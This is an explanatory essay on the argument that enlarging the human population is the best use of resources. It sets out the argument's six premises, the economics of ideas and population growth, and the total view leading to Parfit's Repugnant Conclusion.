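# The population-maximising conclusion in effective altruism and why many adherents reject it

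## The argument in steps and the ideas it uses

The population-maximising conclusion is the claim that enlarging the future population is a better use of resources than the alternatives. Its proponents give two kinds of reason. A larger population contains more exceptional people, whose discoveries or works benefit very many others. It also contains more good lives, which some moral theories consider valuable in themselves. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The conclusion comes up most often in connection with this movement because several habits of reasoning common there seem to lead directly to it, though many adherents reject it.

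Suppose a donor has $1 million. One option is to buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect people from the mosquitoes that carry malaria. According to *Our Top Charities*, a list from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow, the nets GiveWell funded between 2022 and 2024 saved a life for about $5,500. The donor could therefore expect to save roughly 180 people, most of them small children. The other option is to pay for births. In *Do Baby Bonuses Increase Fertility?*, Hartley and Jaros (2026) studied the first baby bonus in the United States, which gives parents in Flint, Michigan, up to $7,500 per newborn. They put the cost at $107,000 for each birth that would not otherwise have happened, so $1 million would lead to about nine more births.

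Each extra birth costs so much because the bonus goes to every parent, including those who would have had the child anyway. Births in Flint in 2024 were about 7.5% above the level of the previous three years. So for every 100 births the city would have had without the programme, the programme pays for 107.5, of which 7.5 are extra. At $7,500 per birth, that comes to a little over $107,000 per extra child. For the bonus to be the better use of money at these prices, an extra birth would have to be worth about twenty saved lives. A child saved from malaria also adds one person to the future population (less any reduction if parents whose children survive go on to have fewer), so nets are an alternative to baby bonuses even for a donor who cares only about numbers. There are also still nets to fund. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, from August 2026, describes a $276 million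 grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects it to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 per death, though another funder pays for much of the distribution.

The argument that births could do more good than other causes rests partly on how effective altruism counts benefits and partly on how much a single birth might lead to.

### Three habits of reasoning

*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes effective altruism as both a research field and a practical movement, whose members look for the best ways to do good and then act on what they find. Scholars at Oxford first formalised the idea, and tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply it. They share a method more than a specific programme of action, and the population argument relies on three parts of that method.

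The first idea is impartiality. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* describes it as helping those who need it most without giving extra weight to people who resemble us or who live near us in space or time. The part about time matters here because it implies that someone born in 2150 counts as much as a neighbour. Impartiality does not settle whether a person who may never be born counts at all.

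Scope sensitivity means letting the size of a benefit govern its importance, so that saving a billion lives matters far more than saving ten. Expected value is a way of doing this under uncertainty: multiply each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and prefer the option with the larger total. The Centre's own example compares a gamble with a sure thing:

- 100 lives × 10% chance = 10 lives expected
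- 5 lives × 100% chance = 5 lives expected

The gamble has the higher expected value, even though it will probably save nobody. Exceptional people are so rare that the population argument would hardly work without this kind of reasoning. If one birth in ten million produces someone whose work saves ten million lives, every birth has an expected benefit of one life saved, although almost none of the children will do such work. These figures are invented, and the lack of real ones is a problem for the argument. The Centre has somewhat less confidence in expected value than in impartiality and scope sensitivity, and it warns that the method is hard to use without exact probabilities.

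### Good lives, possible people and the far future

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about its ingredients, which might include pleasure, satisfied desires and friendship, but the argument works with any of them as long as lives can be placed on a scale with a zero point. A life worth living is above zero, meaning the good in it outweighs the bad for the person living it.

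The EA Forum's *Population ethics* page defines population ethics as the branch of ethics that seeks principles for choosing between alternatives in which different people exist. The alternatives may differ in how many people exist or only in who they are. Ordinary moral rules about helping and harming give little guidance here, because the person who would be helped or harmed doesn't exist under one of the options.

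Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one. *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (Plant, 2023), a review of the book that brought the idea to a general audience, sets out MacAskill's case in three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. Plant finds the case unpersuasive, largely because most far-future people are hypothetical. They will exist only if we act in certain ways, and whether such people count is much less clear than whether people in distant countries do.

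### The demographic facts

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024. It projected a rise to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then a slow fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gave an 80% probability that the population would peak this century, up from the UN's estimate of about 30% ten years earlier. As of October 2026, this was still the UN Population Division's latest projection.

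Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman at which a population neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. It is about 2.1, slightly above two because some children die before they can become parents. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) puts world fertility at about 5 births per woman in 1950. The UN estimates that it was 3.3 in 1990 and 2.3 in 2024. Two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is too low to sustain the population without immigration. The world population is still growing because past growth produced a large number of people who are now of childbearing age. This momentum accounts for 79% of the increase the UN expects up to 2054.

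The decline may come much sooner than the UN projects. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that global fertility is probably already below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, and that they put the global replacement rate nearer 2.2 because child mortality is higher in poor countries. In 37 countries with recent data, parents had about 1.65 million (9.3%) fewer babies than the UN had projected. By contrast, the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. These forecasters differ by 36 years on the date of the peak, but all expect the population to fall after it. Geruso and Spears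 add that where women's lifetime births have dropped to low levels, they have not recovered.

The UN links the earlier and lower peak in world population to long-standing goals of slower population growth and less poverty. Someone who accepted the population-maximising conclusion would consider the same change an enormous loss.

### The six premises

Put at its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

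1. A larger population contains more exceptional people.
2. The work of exceptional people benefits everyone.
3. Each added good life also makes the world better in itself.
4. A larger population now means more people over the long future.
5. Donors and governments can buy extra births cheaply enough to beat other uses of the money.
6. We ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value.

It follows that we ought to spend our resources on enlarging the population.

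Premises 1 and 2 form the instrumental case, that additional people are good because of what they do for others. Premise 3 is the intrinsic case, that additional lives are good in themselves. It usually rests on the total view, the theory that one population is better than another if its total wellbeing is greater. Neither case depends on the other. Hartley and Jaros summarise two economic studies, one relevant to each case. In a 2022 paper by the economist Charles Jones, growth comes from new ideas and ideas come from people, so a shrinking population eventually leads to stagnant living standards. This result does not require an extra life to be good in itself. Adhami, Bils, Jones and Klenow (2025) instead count each additional life as a gain and leave out any effect of population on productivity. They find that world welfare has grown by more than 6% a year since 1960, compared with about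 2% for consumption per person.

So a critic who refutes one case still has to answer the other. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still want more births for the sake of the cures that some of those people will find, because the cures help patients who will exist anyway. Someone who expects machines to make the discoveries can reject premises 1 and 2 and still think that one more happy life improves the world. But premise 5 compares costs and benefits, and either case alone offers less benefit to weigh against the cost. The instrumental case, unlike the intrinsic one, also has to compete with ways of getting the same benefit without more births. A donor who only wants discoveries might do better to pay for the schooling of a gifted child who is already alive.

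The arithmetic behind premise 4 supports it less than one might expect. If fertility stays at *F* births per woman and replacement is 2.1, each generation is *r* = *F*/2.1 times the size of the one before. One extra person today then adds 1 + *r* + *r*² + … people over all of time, including that person. When *r* is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 7 people at a fertility of 1.8 and about 2.6 at 1.3. The extra person adds someone to every later generation, for as long as humanity lasts, only if fertility returns to replacement. The low fertility that leads many people to want more births therefore also reduces the number of descendants each extra birth brings. If population instead grows until it reaches a fixed ceiling, extra births now make it reach that ceiling sooner but do not raise it.

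The evidence on premise 5 varies widely. Hartley and Jaros report an estimated cost of about C$15,000 per extra birth for a Quebec scheme that ran from 1988 to 1997, and more than A$100,000 for an Australian bonus of 2004. A Spanish grant of €2,500 did not appear to raise fertility. Even the Quebec figure is more than GiveWell pays to save a life, and it may be too low, since Geruso and Spears find that such programmes can change annual birth figures a lot without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Hartley and Jaros acknowledge a similar doubt about the Flint estimate, because some parents may have brought forward a birth they already planned and others may have moved to the city to collect the money. A defender of premise 5 would do better to look for obstacles to remove, and Hartley and Jaros suggest child car seat laws. Many cars cannot fit three seats across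 the back, and mothers of two children young enough to need seats are 0.73 percentage points less likely to give birth again in a given year. Changing the law would require no subsidy, but the seats presumably protect some children, which would count against relaxing the rules.

Premise 6 goes further than effective altruism does. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, separates the movement from utilitarianism on this point. A person can take up effective altruism as one of several projects in their life, and can pursue it within moral limits on what they may do to others. Chappell claims that taking part is good and better than not taking part, but leaves open whether anyone is obliged to.

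### Where people leave the argument, and who accepts all of it

Critics object to different steps of the argument. Those who think lack of opportunity holds back discovery more than lack of births doubt premise 1, or at least doubt that a larger population yields many more people who get to use their talent. Those who expect machines to take over discovery doubt that premise 2 will matter for much longer. Philosophers who accept neutrality about adding people, the view that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, deny premise 3. Many effective altruists grant that more people would be good but deny premise 5, because they think the same money does more when spent on saving lives or reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. People who hold that nobody has a duty to have children deny premise 6,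 at least where it would turn a better outcome into an obligation. Others find no fault in any single premise but still don't accept the conclusion, which effective altruists call getting off the train to crazy town. They deny that a chain of plausible steps has the authority to settle what we should do.

Few people seem to assert all six premises at once. MacAskill comes close on the ethics, since Plant reports that MacAskill adopts a theory almost identical in practice to the total view. But the main proposals Plant finds in the book are to reduce the chance of premature extinction, strengthen liberal institutions and build up longtermism as a research field, not to raise birth rates. Chappell lists the movement's four main causes as global health and development, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks, and building the movement itself. Pronatalism, or support for higher birth rates,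 is not on that list.

Discussion on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, is split. One list includes both Joe Carlsmith's *Against neutrality about creating happy lives* (2021) and Magnus Vinding's critique of MacAskill on whether it is good to make happy people. Ben Smith argues in a 2024 post that if pronatalism succeeded, it would cause too much animal suffering to be a net positive. When someone asked in 2023 which effective altruism groups were working on fertility rates, readers voted the question down to minus 18, though they may have been reacting to the wording as much as the idea. Another member asked in 2021, "Is EA just about population growth?" People often raise the full conclusion this way, as something effective altruists should believe if they followed their own principles, and those who raise it are frequently critics who expect effective altruists to reject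 it.

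## The case that more people bring more exceptional people

The claim that a larger population contains more exceptional people goes back at least to 1682, when the English economist William Petty wrote that "one ingenious curious man" was more likely to turn up among 4 million people than among 400. Julian Simon, an American economist who argued for decades against fears of overpopulation, repeats the remark in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource*. The book's title refers to human ingenuity. Simon grants that extra people are a burden at first, but he thinks their contribution to useful knowledge outweighs that burden in the long run.

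Crawford (2024), who writes about the history of technology, calculates that if a genius is someone with one-in-a-million intelligence, every extra billion people brings another thousand geniuses. Crawford is answering people who want a much smaller population, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose ideal is below two billion. By Crawford's definition, a population that size would have fewer than 2,000 geniuses, compared with about 8,200 today. Crawford doesn't accept the total view, because it can rank a huge population of barely happy people above a smaller one of thriving people. The essay instead makes a purely instrumental case, offering what it calls selfish reasons to want more humans.

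The best-known version of this argument comes from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He said he hoped that a trillion people would one day live in the solar system, mostly on giant space stations. This population, he said, would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins at any given time (Mollman, 2023, *Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk say human population not nearly big enough*).

That works out at one Mozart per billion people, which is a much stricter standard than Crawford's and implies that about eight Mozarts are alive now. The world had about 720 million people in 1750, six years before Mozart's birth, according to the estimates used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). Today's eight may be composing film scores, or may never have had access to a piano. The rate is a guess from one famous case, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that the number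 of such people rises with population.

### More geniuses or a greater one

If a share *p* of people are above some level of talent, a population of *N* contains *Np* of them. Doubling the population doubles their number, as long as *p* stays the same. If talent follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes human height, the talent of the single best person does not rise in proportion to the population. About one person in a million is more than 4.75 standard deviations (the distribution's unit of spread) above average. The last column below gives the level that we should expect just one person in the population to exceed.

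| Population | One-in-a-million people | Level of the best person (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 6.3 |
| 16 billion | 16,000 | 6.4 |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 7.0 |

Going from 8 billion people to a trillion would multiply the number of geniuses by 125 and raise the ability of the most able person by 0.7 standard deviations. That would be about 10 points on an IQ test, where a standard deviation is 15 points, if any test could measure people so far from the average.

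So population growth helps a lot with problems that need more people of a kind that already exists. In medicine, for example, there are thousands of diseases, and a thousand more gifted researchers could work on a thousand more of them. Growth helps much less if a problem needs a greater mind than any now alive. Bezos's remark about a thousand Einsteins describes the first kind of benefit, because the best of those physicists might not be much better than Einstein.

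The bell curve is only an assumption, though, and achievement looks more lopsided than height, with a few people producing much of the best work. If the share of people whose achievement exceeds *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², the highest achievement among *N* people grows with the square root of *N*. The best person in a population 125 times as large would then achieve about 11 times as much. The benefit of a larger population therefore depends heavily on the shape of the distribution's upper tail, which nobody has measured for people as rare as one in a billion, let alone one in a trillion.

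More births also shorten the wait for an exceptional person. At roughly 130 million births a year, a one-in-100-billion person is born about every 770 years on average. With twice as many births, the average wait is 385 years. The level of the best person alive rises slowly as population grows, but doubling births halves the average wait for someone at any fixed level.

### Why one discovery can serve everyone

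A larger population also has more people to feed, house and cure. If each genius could help only a fixed number of people, as a surgeon does, more geniuses would leave each person no better off. The argument therefore depends on a special property of ideas, which Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics.

Most goods are rival, meaning that one person's use of them leaves less for others. A bed net over one child's bed can't protect a child in the next village. Ideas are non-rival. One of Romer's favourite examples is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and a little sugar that saves children with severe diarrhoea. The ingredients are rival, but once someone had found the right proportions, any number of parents could use the recipe at the same time.

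A firm that wants to double its output of an antibiotic can build a second laboratory with identical equipment and equally skilled chemists. It doesn't have to invent the drug again, so doubling these rival inputs is enough to double output. If the firm also improves the recipe, output more than doubles, which economists call increasing returns to scale. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but one new spreadsheet program can help them all. Income per person therefore depends on machines *per person* and on the *total* stock of ideas.

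Patents can keep people from using an idea, and societies can forget one, as happened with Roman concrete. Jones treats these as complications that do not change the main point.

### From ideas to growth

Romer's 1990 model and Jones's later version of it need only a few symbols. Let *A* be the stock of ideas, measured by how much a worker can produce with them. Let *L* be the population. A fixed share *s* of people do research, so there are *R* = *sL* researchers. Everyone else makes goods, and each of them makes *A* units. Output per person is then:

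*y* = *A*(1 − *s*)

Since *s* is fixed, incomes grow exactly as fast as ideas do. (The full model allows ideas to raise output by more or less than this.) What remains is to say how fast ideas grow. Romer assumed that each researcher raises the stock by a fixed percentage, θ, a year:

growth rate of *A* = θ*R*

On this assumption, a constant number of researchers produces constant growth, and a rising number produces faster and faster growth. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, shows how badly the second prediction fits. American research effort has increased many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has held steady or fallen. Jones therefore divides by a term that gets larger as ideas accumulate:

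growth rate of *A* = θ*R* / *A*ᵝ

Here β is a measure of how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Setting β to zero gives Romer's equation back.

In the long run the growth rate settles at a constant, the steady state. For that to happen, *R* and *A*ᵝ have to grow at the same rate, since otherwise the fraction would keep changing. *R* grows at the rate of the population, *n*. *A*ᵝ grows at β times the growth rate of *A*. Setting these equal gives the result that matters most for the instrumental case:

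long-run growth of income per person = *n*/β

If population growth stops, this long-run rate is zero. Jones puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, so population growth of 1% a year would sustain income growth of about a third of 1% a year, far below the 2% the United States has averaged for 150 years. Jones attributes only about a fifth of American growth since 1950 to population. The rest came from changes that cannot go on forever, such as rising education.

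The equation also implies that a larger population is richer per person at a given moment. Along the steady path, *A* is proportional to *L* raised to the power 1/β. With β at 3, a world with twice as many people would be 26% richer per person. Bezos's trillion people, growing at the same rate as a world of 8 billion, would each be five times as rich. That is a big gain, but 80 years of growth at 2% would bring about as much. The calculation also leaves out everything rival, including land.

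*L* here should be the combined population of all countries that share ideas. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use what the rest of the world invents, not because Belgians invented a lot of technology. An extra inventor therefore helps people everywhere, which suits an impartial donor. A government that pays for births gets only a small part of the benefit, and Kremer notes that it may prefer to let other countries do the inventing.

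Jones doubts that better researchers could substitute for more researchers indefinitely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years of it might double what that researcher can do, but the next generation also gets 20 years and ends up at the same level. Education therefore gives a large gain once, whereas a population can in principle keep growing. In practice population growth is limited too, since at 1% a year today's population would pass a trillion in about 480 years. A donor choosing between a school and a baby bonus today is comparing two limited gains, and the model gives no reason to prefer the bonus.

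The theory has an audience close to effective altruism. Jones gave the 2021 lecture *The past and future of economic growth* in a series that Oxford's economics department set up with the Global Priorities Institute, which studies how an impartial person could do the most good.

### What a shrinking population would lose

The equation is easier to understand after a small rearrangement. *A*ᵝ grows at β times the growth rate of *A*, so the amount added to it each year is βθ*R*. In other words, every year of work by one researcher adds the same fixed amount to *A*ᵝ, whenever it takes place. How much a civilisation knows depends on how many years of research its people have done in total. (Jones also allows for duplication, where several people look for the same thing at once. In that case, research spread over a longer time would achieve more.)

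With a constant population, the total amount of research done keeps rising, so people keep getting richer, but more and more slowly. The total can't exceed a fixed limit if the population shrinks. For example, if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research will equal what today's number of researchers would do in 100 years.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what this would mean for incomes. If productivity is growing by 1% a year when population starts to fall by 1% a year, and β is 3, then *A*ᵝ is initially growing by 3% a year. A hundred years' worth of additions of that size would make *A*ᵝ four times as large as it is now, and *A* about 1.6 times as large. Incomes would level off about 60% above today's, a rise that would take about 24 years at the historical American growth rate. With some duplication and a lower β, the rise in incomes is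 about 90%. Romer's equation gives 170%, because there each researcher's percentage contribution never shrinks.

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because the population gradually vanishes. The alternative is an Expanding Cosmos, where a growing number of people get steadily richer. When Jones lets families in the model choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policy too late can remain stuck on the path to the Empty Planet.

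In a growing population, one more researcher makes discoveries come a little earlier, and the difference fades as others do the same work. In a shrinking population, the total amount of research is limited, so some of that researcher's discoveries might otherwise never happen. Low fertility therefore reduces the number of descendants an extra child brings, as calculated in the first section, but makes that child's own discoveries more important. The model assumes that people have to do the research. If machines could do it, they would count towards *R* as well, and the ceiling would no longer depend on births.

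### A million years of population

Kremer's 1993 paper is the best-known attempt to check the theory against history. It adds an older idea, from the economist Thomas Malthus, that for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed. When someone invented a better plough, the population grew until incomes fell back to their previous level. Kremer also assumes that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. In a footnote, he credits the idea to Ted Baxter, a character in an American television comedy who planned to have six children in the hope that one would solve the population problem.

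Under these two assumptions, technology grows in proportion to the number of people, and the number of people grows in step with technology. The growth rate of a population should therefore be proportional to its size, so a population twice as large should have twice the growth rate.

Until about 1960, the world's population growth rate rose roughly in line with its population. Growth was about 0.06% a year in the year 1, when there were 170 million people, 0.2% in 1650, when there were 545 million, and 2% in 1960, when there were 3 billion. Over Kremer's whole series, which starts a million years ago, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The oldest figures rest on archaeology and are very rough, but prehistoric growth was clearly tiny.

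This pattern did not continue. In 1960 three engineers extended the same sort of curve and calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, which was last month. Kremer assumes the forecast was a joke. At today's population, Kremer's simple model would predict growth of more than 4% a year, but the actual rate is below 1%. In Kremer's fuller model, growth slows because once people become rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise. That is plausible, but it also means that population growth no longer shows how fast technology is improving, so the test works only for the past.

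Kremer gives a good reason to doubt that the growth of knowledge depends only on existing knowledge and not on the number of people. If population played no part, each doubling of technology would have to make technology grow about eight times as fast to fit the long historical record. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise anything like eightfold.

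The other test uses a natural experiment that began around 10,000 BC, when the ice caps melted and rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions of the world. If people in each region started with similar tools and lived at about the same density, the larger regions had more potential inventors. Those regions should therefore have had more advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus's voyage renewed contact.

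| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer finds that technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of getting this order by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

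Those odds are stronger evidence against luck than against other explanations. Anything else that increases with land area would produce the same order, and a larger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates. The sizes of the gaps fit the model less well than the order does. When Kremer sets the model to match the Old World, it predicts about 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated figure. The comparison makes it hard to believe that population size had no effect on invention over ten thousand years, but it doesn't show how much a billion extra people would add now, when everyone shares the same ideas.

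Kremer also gives reasons why the model "should not be taken as a call for increased population." If people invent more when they are richer, extra births that lower incomes could slow invention for a while, although by Kremer's figures this would require a person's chance of inventing something to rise faster than the cube of income. The model also leaves out exhaustible resources and any ultimate limit to technology.

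### Progress without geniuses

The equations of Romer, Jones and Kremer include the number of people but treat everyone as equally able. Spears and Geruso, the economists cited earlier on low fertility, make this point explicitly in their case against depopulation in *After the Spike* (2025). They argue that progress would still depend on the number of people even if everyone were equally clever and creative. One of their examples is Kangaroo Mother Care, in which a mother keeps an underweight newborn warm against her skin. It began in Colombia in 1978, many people have improved it since, and it now saves babies in India.

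Simon had similarly argued that scientific geniuses, "if that term is meaningful," are only one part of how knowledge grows. His examples include a taxi dispatcher who finds a slightly better way to deploy ten cabs and a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat. His fullest example is a machine for lifting plasterboard to a ceiling. A man in Illinois patented a hand-cranked model after tinkering with a device his father had built. A professional plasterboard fitter bought one and added a motor, and the two then worked together to sell it.

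Most of Crawford's other reasons for wanting a larger population don't depend on outliers either. Workers in a bigger economy can specialise more. A bigger market also makes some inventions worth building. A threshing machine, for example, cost too much for a craftsman to make for one town but paid for itself across a region. People with unusual tastes or interests are more likely to find each other, and a composer is more likely to find the right lyricist.

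If Spears and Geruso are right, the instrumental case holds even without premise 1, that a larger population contains more exceptional people. It also depends less on the tail of the talent distribution, which nobody can measure. In the first section's example, one birth in ten million produces someone whose work saves ten million lives. Suppose instead that all ten million people make small contributions that together save as many lives. The expected benefit per birth is the same, but it doesn't depend on one person in ten million, so a donor who distrusts long shots has less reason to object.

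On the other hand, the argument now depends on ordinary people being able to contribute. Simon faces this when asking why China and India, with so many people, didn't lead the world in technology. He answers that they were too poor to educate most of their people. For earlier periods, he follows the philosopher David Hume in arguing that China was a single empire whose rulers could block new ideas, while Europe's small states competed. This seems reasonable, but it implies that institutions can outweigh a very large difference in population.

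In a lecture in Simon's honour, the science writer Matt Ridley argued that what counts is how well people communicate, not how many there are, and that this is how small places such as Athens, Genoa and Holland could lead the world. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib in 2012 that population size and communication both matter, since two people linked by Skype wouldn't invent much, and neither would a trillion people in solitary confinement. Ridley agreed that 10,000 people are a lot better than 5,000, but was not convinced that a billion are better than 500 million.

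Caplan is right that both matter, and Ridley's small places are weaker evidence than they seem. They drew migrants and customers from a much larger area, so their own populations understate how many people contributed to their success. Tasmania, which Ridley also cites, doesn't settle the question, because it was both small and isolated. Ridley's doubt about the second 500 million still has some force, because none of Kremer's evidence comes from a connected world of billions like the one in which anyone would now be paying for births.

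### More destructive people

A larger population would also contain more exceptionally harmful people. Business Insider's *Jeff Bezos wants a solar system with a trillion people* (2023) estimated, partly as a joke, how many serial killers a trillion people would include. Researchers counted 12 active serial killers in the United States in 2018, or about one for every 27 million people. At that rate, a trillion people would include about 37,000 serial killers, or 37 for every Einstein if there were 1,000 Einsteins.

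However, the ratio is the same today, and the two groups affect other people differently. A murderer kills a limited number of people, so with 125 times as many murderers among 125 times as many people, each person's risk of being killed is unchanged. But a discovery can help everyone, so each person in the larger population benefits from 125 times as many discoverers. The rate of harm can also fall. Business Insider notes that the number of serial killers has fallen since the late 1980s, probably because of better surveillance.

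This answer doesn't cover harm that spreads as ideas do. Someone who released an engineered virus could hurt as many people as the virus could reach, and a dictator's ideology can outlive the dictator. MasterResource, an energy blog, quotes Simon's general reply to worries about destructive people, "Human beings create more than they destroy." That looks right as a summary of history, since people now live longer and are richer than their ancestors. But until recently no individual had the means to kill a large part of humanity. And if anyone had wiped out the species, nobody would be left to assess the record, so our good record is weaker evidence than it seems.

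Suppose, as a worst case, that one birth in a trillion produces a person who will end civilisation. A population of 8 billion with 80-year lives has about 100 million births a year, so it would last about 10,000 years on average. A population of a trillion would last about 80 years. But in both cases about a trillion people are born before the end, and in Jones's model, leaving duplication aside, they do the same total amount of research and reach the same level of knowledge. The shorter span is therefore not a decisive objection to Bezos's plan. The larger population also has an advantage against dangers whose timing doesn't depend on population, such as asteroids, because it will have learned more by the time one comes.

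So the objection doesn't show that a larger population is worse, because the answer depends heavily on whether the chance of disaster *per person* rises or falls as knowledge grows. Destructive people can use new discoveries to build better weapons, but everyone else can use them to develop vaccines and early warning systems. The risk also depends on where people live. A virus that could reach every city on Earth might never reach most of the space stations in the solar system Bezos envisions.

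## The case that more good lives make a better world

The last section was about the good that extra people do for others. According to the intrinsic case, what they get from being alive also counts, so a happy child makes the world better even if the child never invents anything.

### The total view

Most versions of the intrinsic case rest on the total view, which ranks populations by their combined wellbeing. If *n* people have wellbeing levels from *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, with an average of *w̄*, the value of the population is:

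*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = *n* × *w̄*

A person with wellbeing of 60 adds 60 to the total, regardless of how many other people exist or how happy they are. A person whose life is bad overall subtracts from it. If crowding makes life worse for everyone else, that loss counts too, so a population 1% larger is better only if average wellbeing falls by less than about 1%.

On the total view, saving a two-year-old from malaria adds about as much good as a birth, because the child gains almost a whole life. At the prices in the first section, bed nets therefore still do far more good than baby bonuses.

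In *After the Spike*, Spears and Geruso start from a principle that is easier to accept than a formula. Their principle, "More Good is Better," is that the world is better, other things being equal, if there is more good in it, including more good lives. Chappell also endorses it and thinks it should be uncontroversial, since it concerns only what is better, not what anyone has to do about it.

People sometimes point out that nobody complained of a shortage of people when the world's population was half its present size. In reply, Spears and Geruso ask you to imagine that half the people you know and love had never existed. You wouldn't miss them, because you wouldn't know whom you were missing. But when you compare that world with the real one, you are surely glad that those people exist. Strangers' lives matter too, so we should be glad of extra good lives in general.

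The example works partly because it is about people we already love. It is less persuasive in the other direction, since few of us are sad that we don't have twice as many friends. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) treats this difference as a bias. In one example, Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but leave them slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to. They have the child, Sally, anyway, and 20 years later the friend says at dinner that it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people would find the advice reasonable and the dinner remark outrageous, though the friend is making the same claim both times.

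Huemer concludes that we undervalue people who don't exist yet. One could also conclude that we overvalue people once we have met them, or that the remark is outrageous mainly because Sally is at the table. The two reactions conflict, but the example alone doesn't show which one to give up.

MacAskill defends the total view in chapter 8 of *What We Owe the Future*. As Plant describes the chapter, MacAskill first rejects neutrality about adding people, which the next section discusses. Almost any large policy changes who is born later. If a policy leads to Bob's birth instead of Angela's, and Bob is happier than Angela would have been, the result isn't better *for* either of them, but the total view can still count it as better for the world. Plant considers the defence, at about four pages, too short for such a disputed theory.

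MacAskill doesn't quite adopt the total view, because he is uncertain which theory is right. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the total view and 20% confident in a theory that values an extra life at its wellbeing minus 30. Weighting each theory by that confidence gives an extra life at level *w* a value of 0.8*w* + 0.2(*w* − 30), or *w* − 6. Adding a life is then an improvement only if its wellbeing is above 6, which is a little better than barely worth living. These numbers are only an illustration, but uncertainty can lead in this way to what MacAskill calls a "low but positive" critical level.

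### How the Repugnant Conclusion follows

Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion. The total view therefore ranks the second population higher, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It follows however happy the first population is, because a large enough population at level 1 will always have a higher total.

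Rejecting the formula while keeping the principle that more good is better may not avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also found an argument for it that doesn't involve adding up anyone's wellbeing. Here is Huemer's version, using the populations above.

| World | Who lives in it | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 80 | 800 billion |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 81, plus 990 billion others at 0.1 | 909 billion |
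| Z | The same trillion people as in A+, all at 1 | 1,000 billion |

1. A+ is better than A, because everyone in A gains a point and the new people have lives worth living. Huemer calls this premise benign addition. Parfit's original premise, mere addition, leaves the first group at 80 and claims only that adding people with good lives doesn't make the world worse.
2. Z is better than A+. The two worlds have the same people, but Z has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. The premise, non-anti-egalitarianism, is that equality doesn't make things worse.
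3. Z is therefore better than A. The premise is transitivity: if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Rocché's *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction* presents Parfit's version as a paradox, in which we can't consistently hold all three premises and deny the Repugnant Conclusion. "More Good is Better" already implies the first premise, so anyone who accepts it has to reject one of the other two or accept that Z is better than A.

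Tännsjö (2020) explains in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* that the argument also works in small steps, so it doesn't depend on the sudden drop from 81 to 1, which can look like a trick. For example, 10 billion people start at 80 and another 10 billion are added at 40. Everyone is then levelled to 61, so half lose 19 points and half gain 21. After 16 rounds in the same proportions, there are about 655 trillion people at a wellbeing of about 1. Anyone who rejects the result has to identify the round in which the world got worse.

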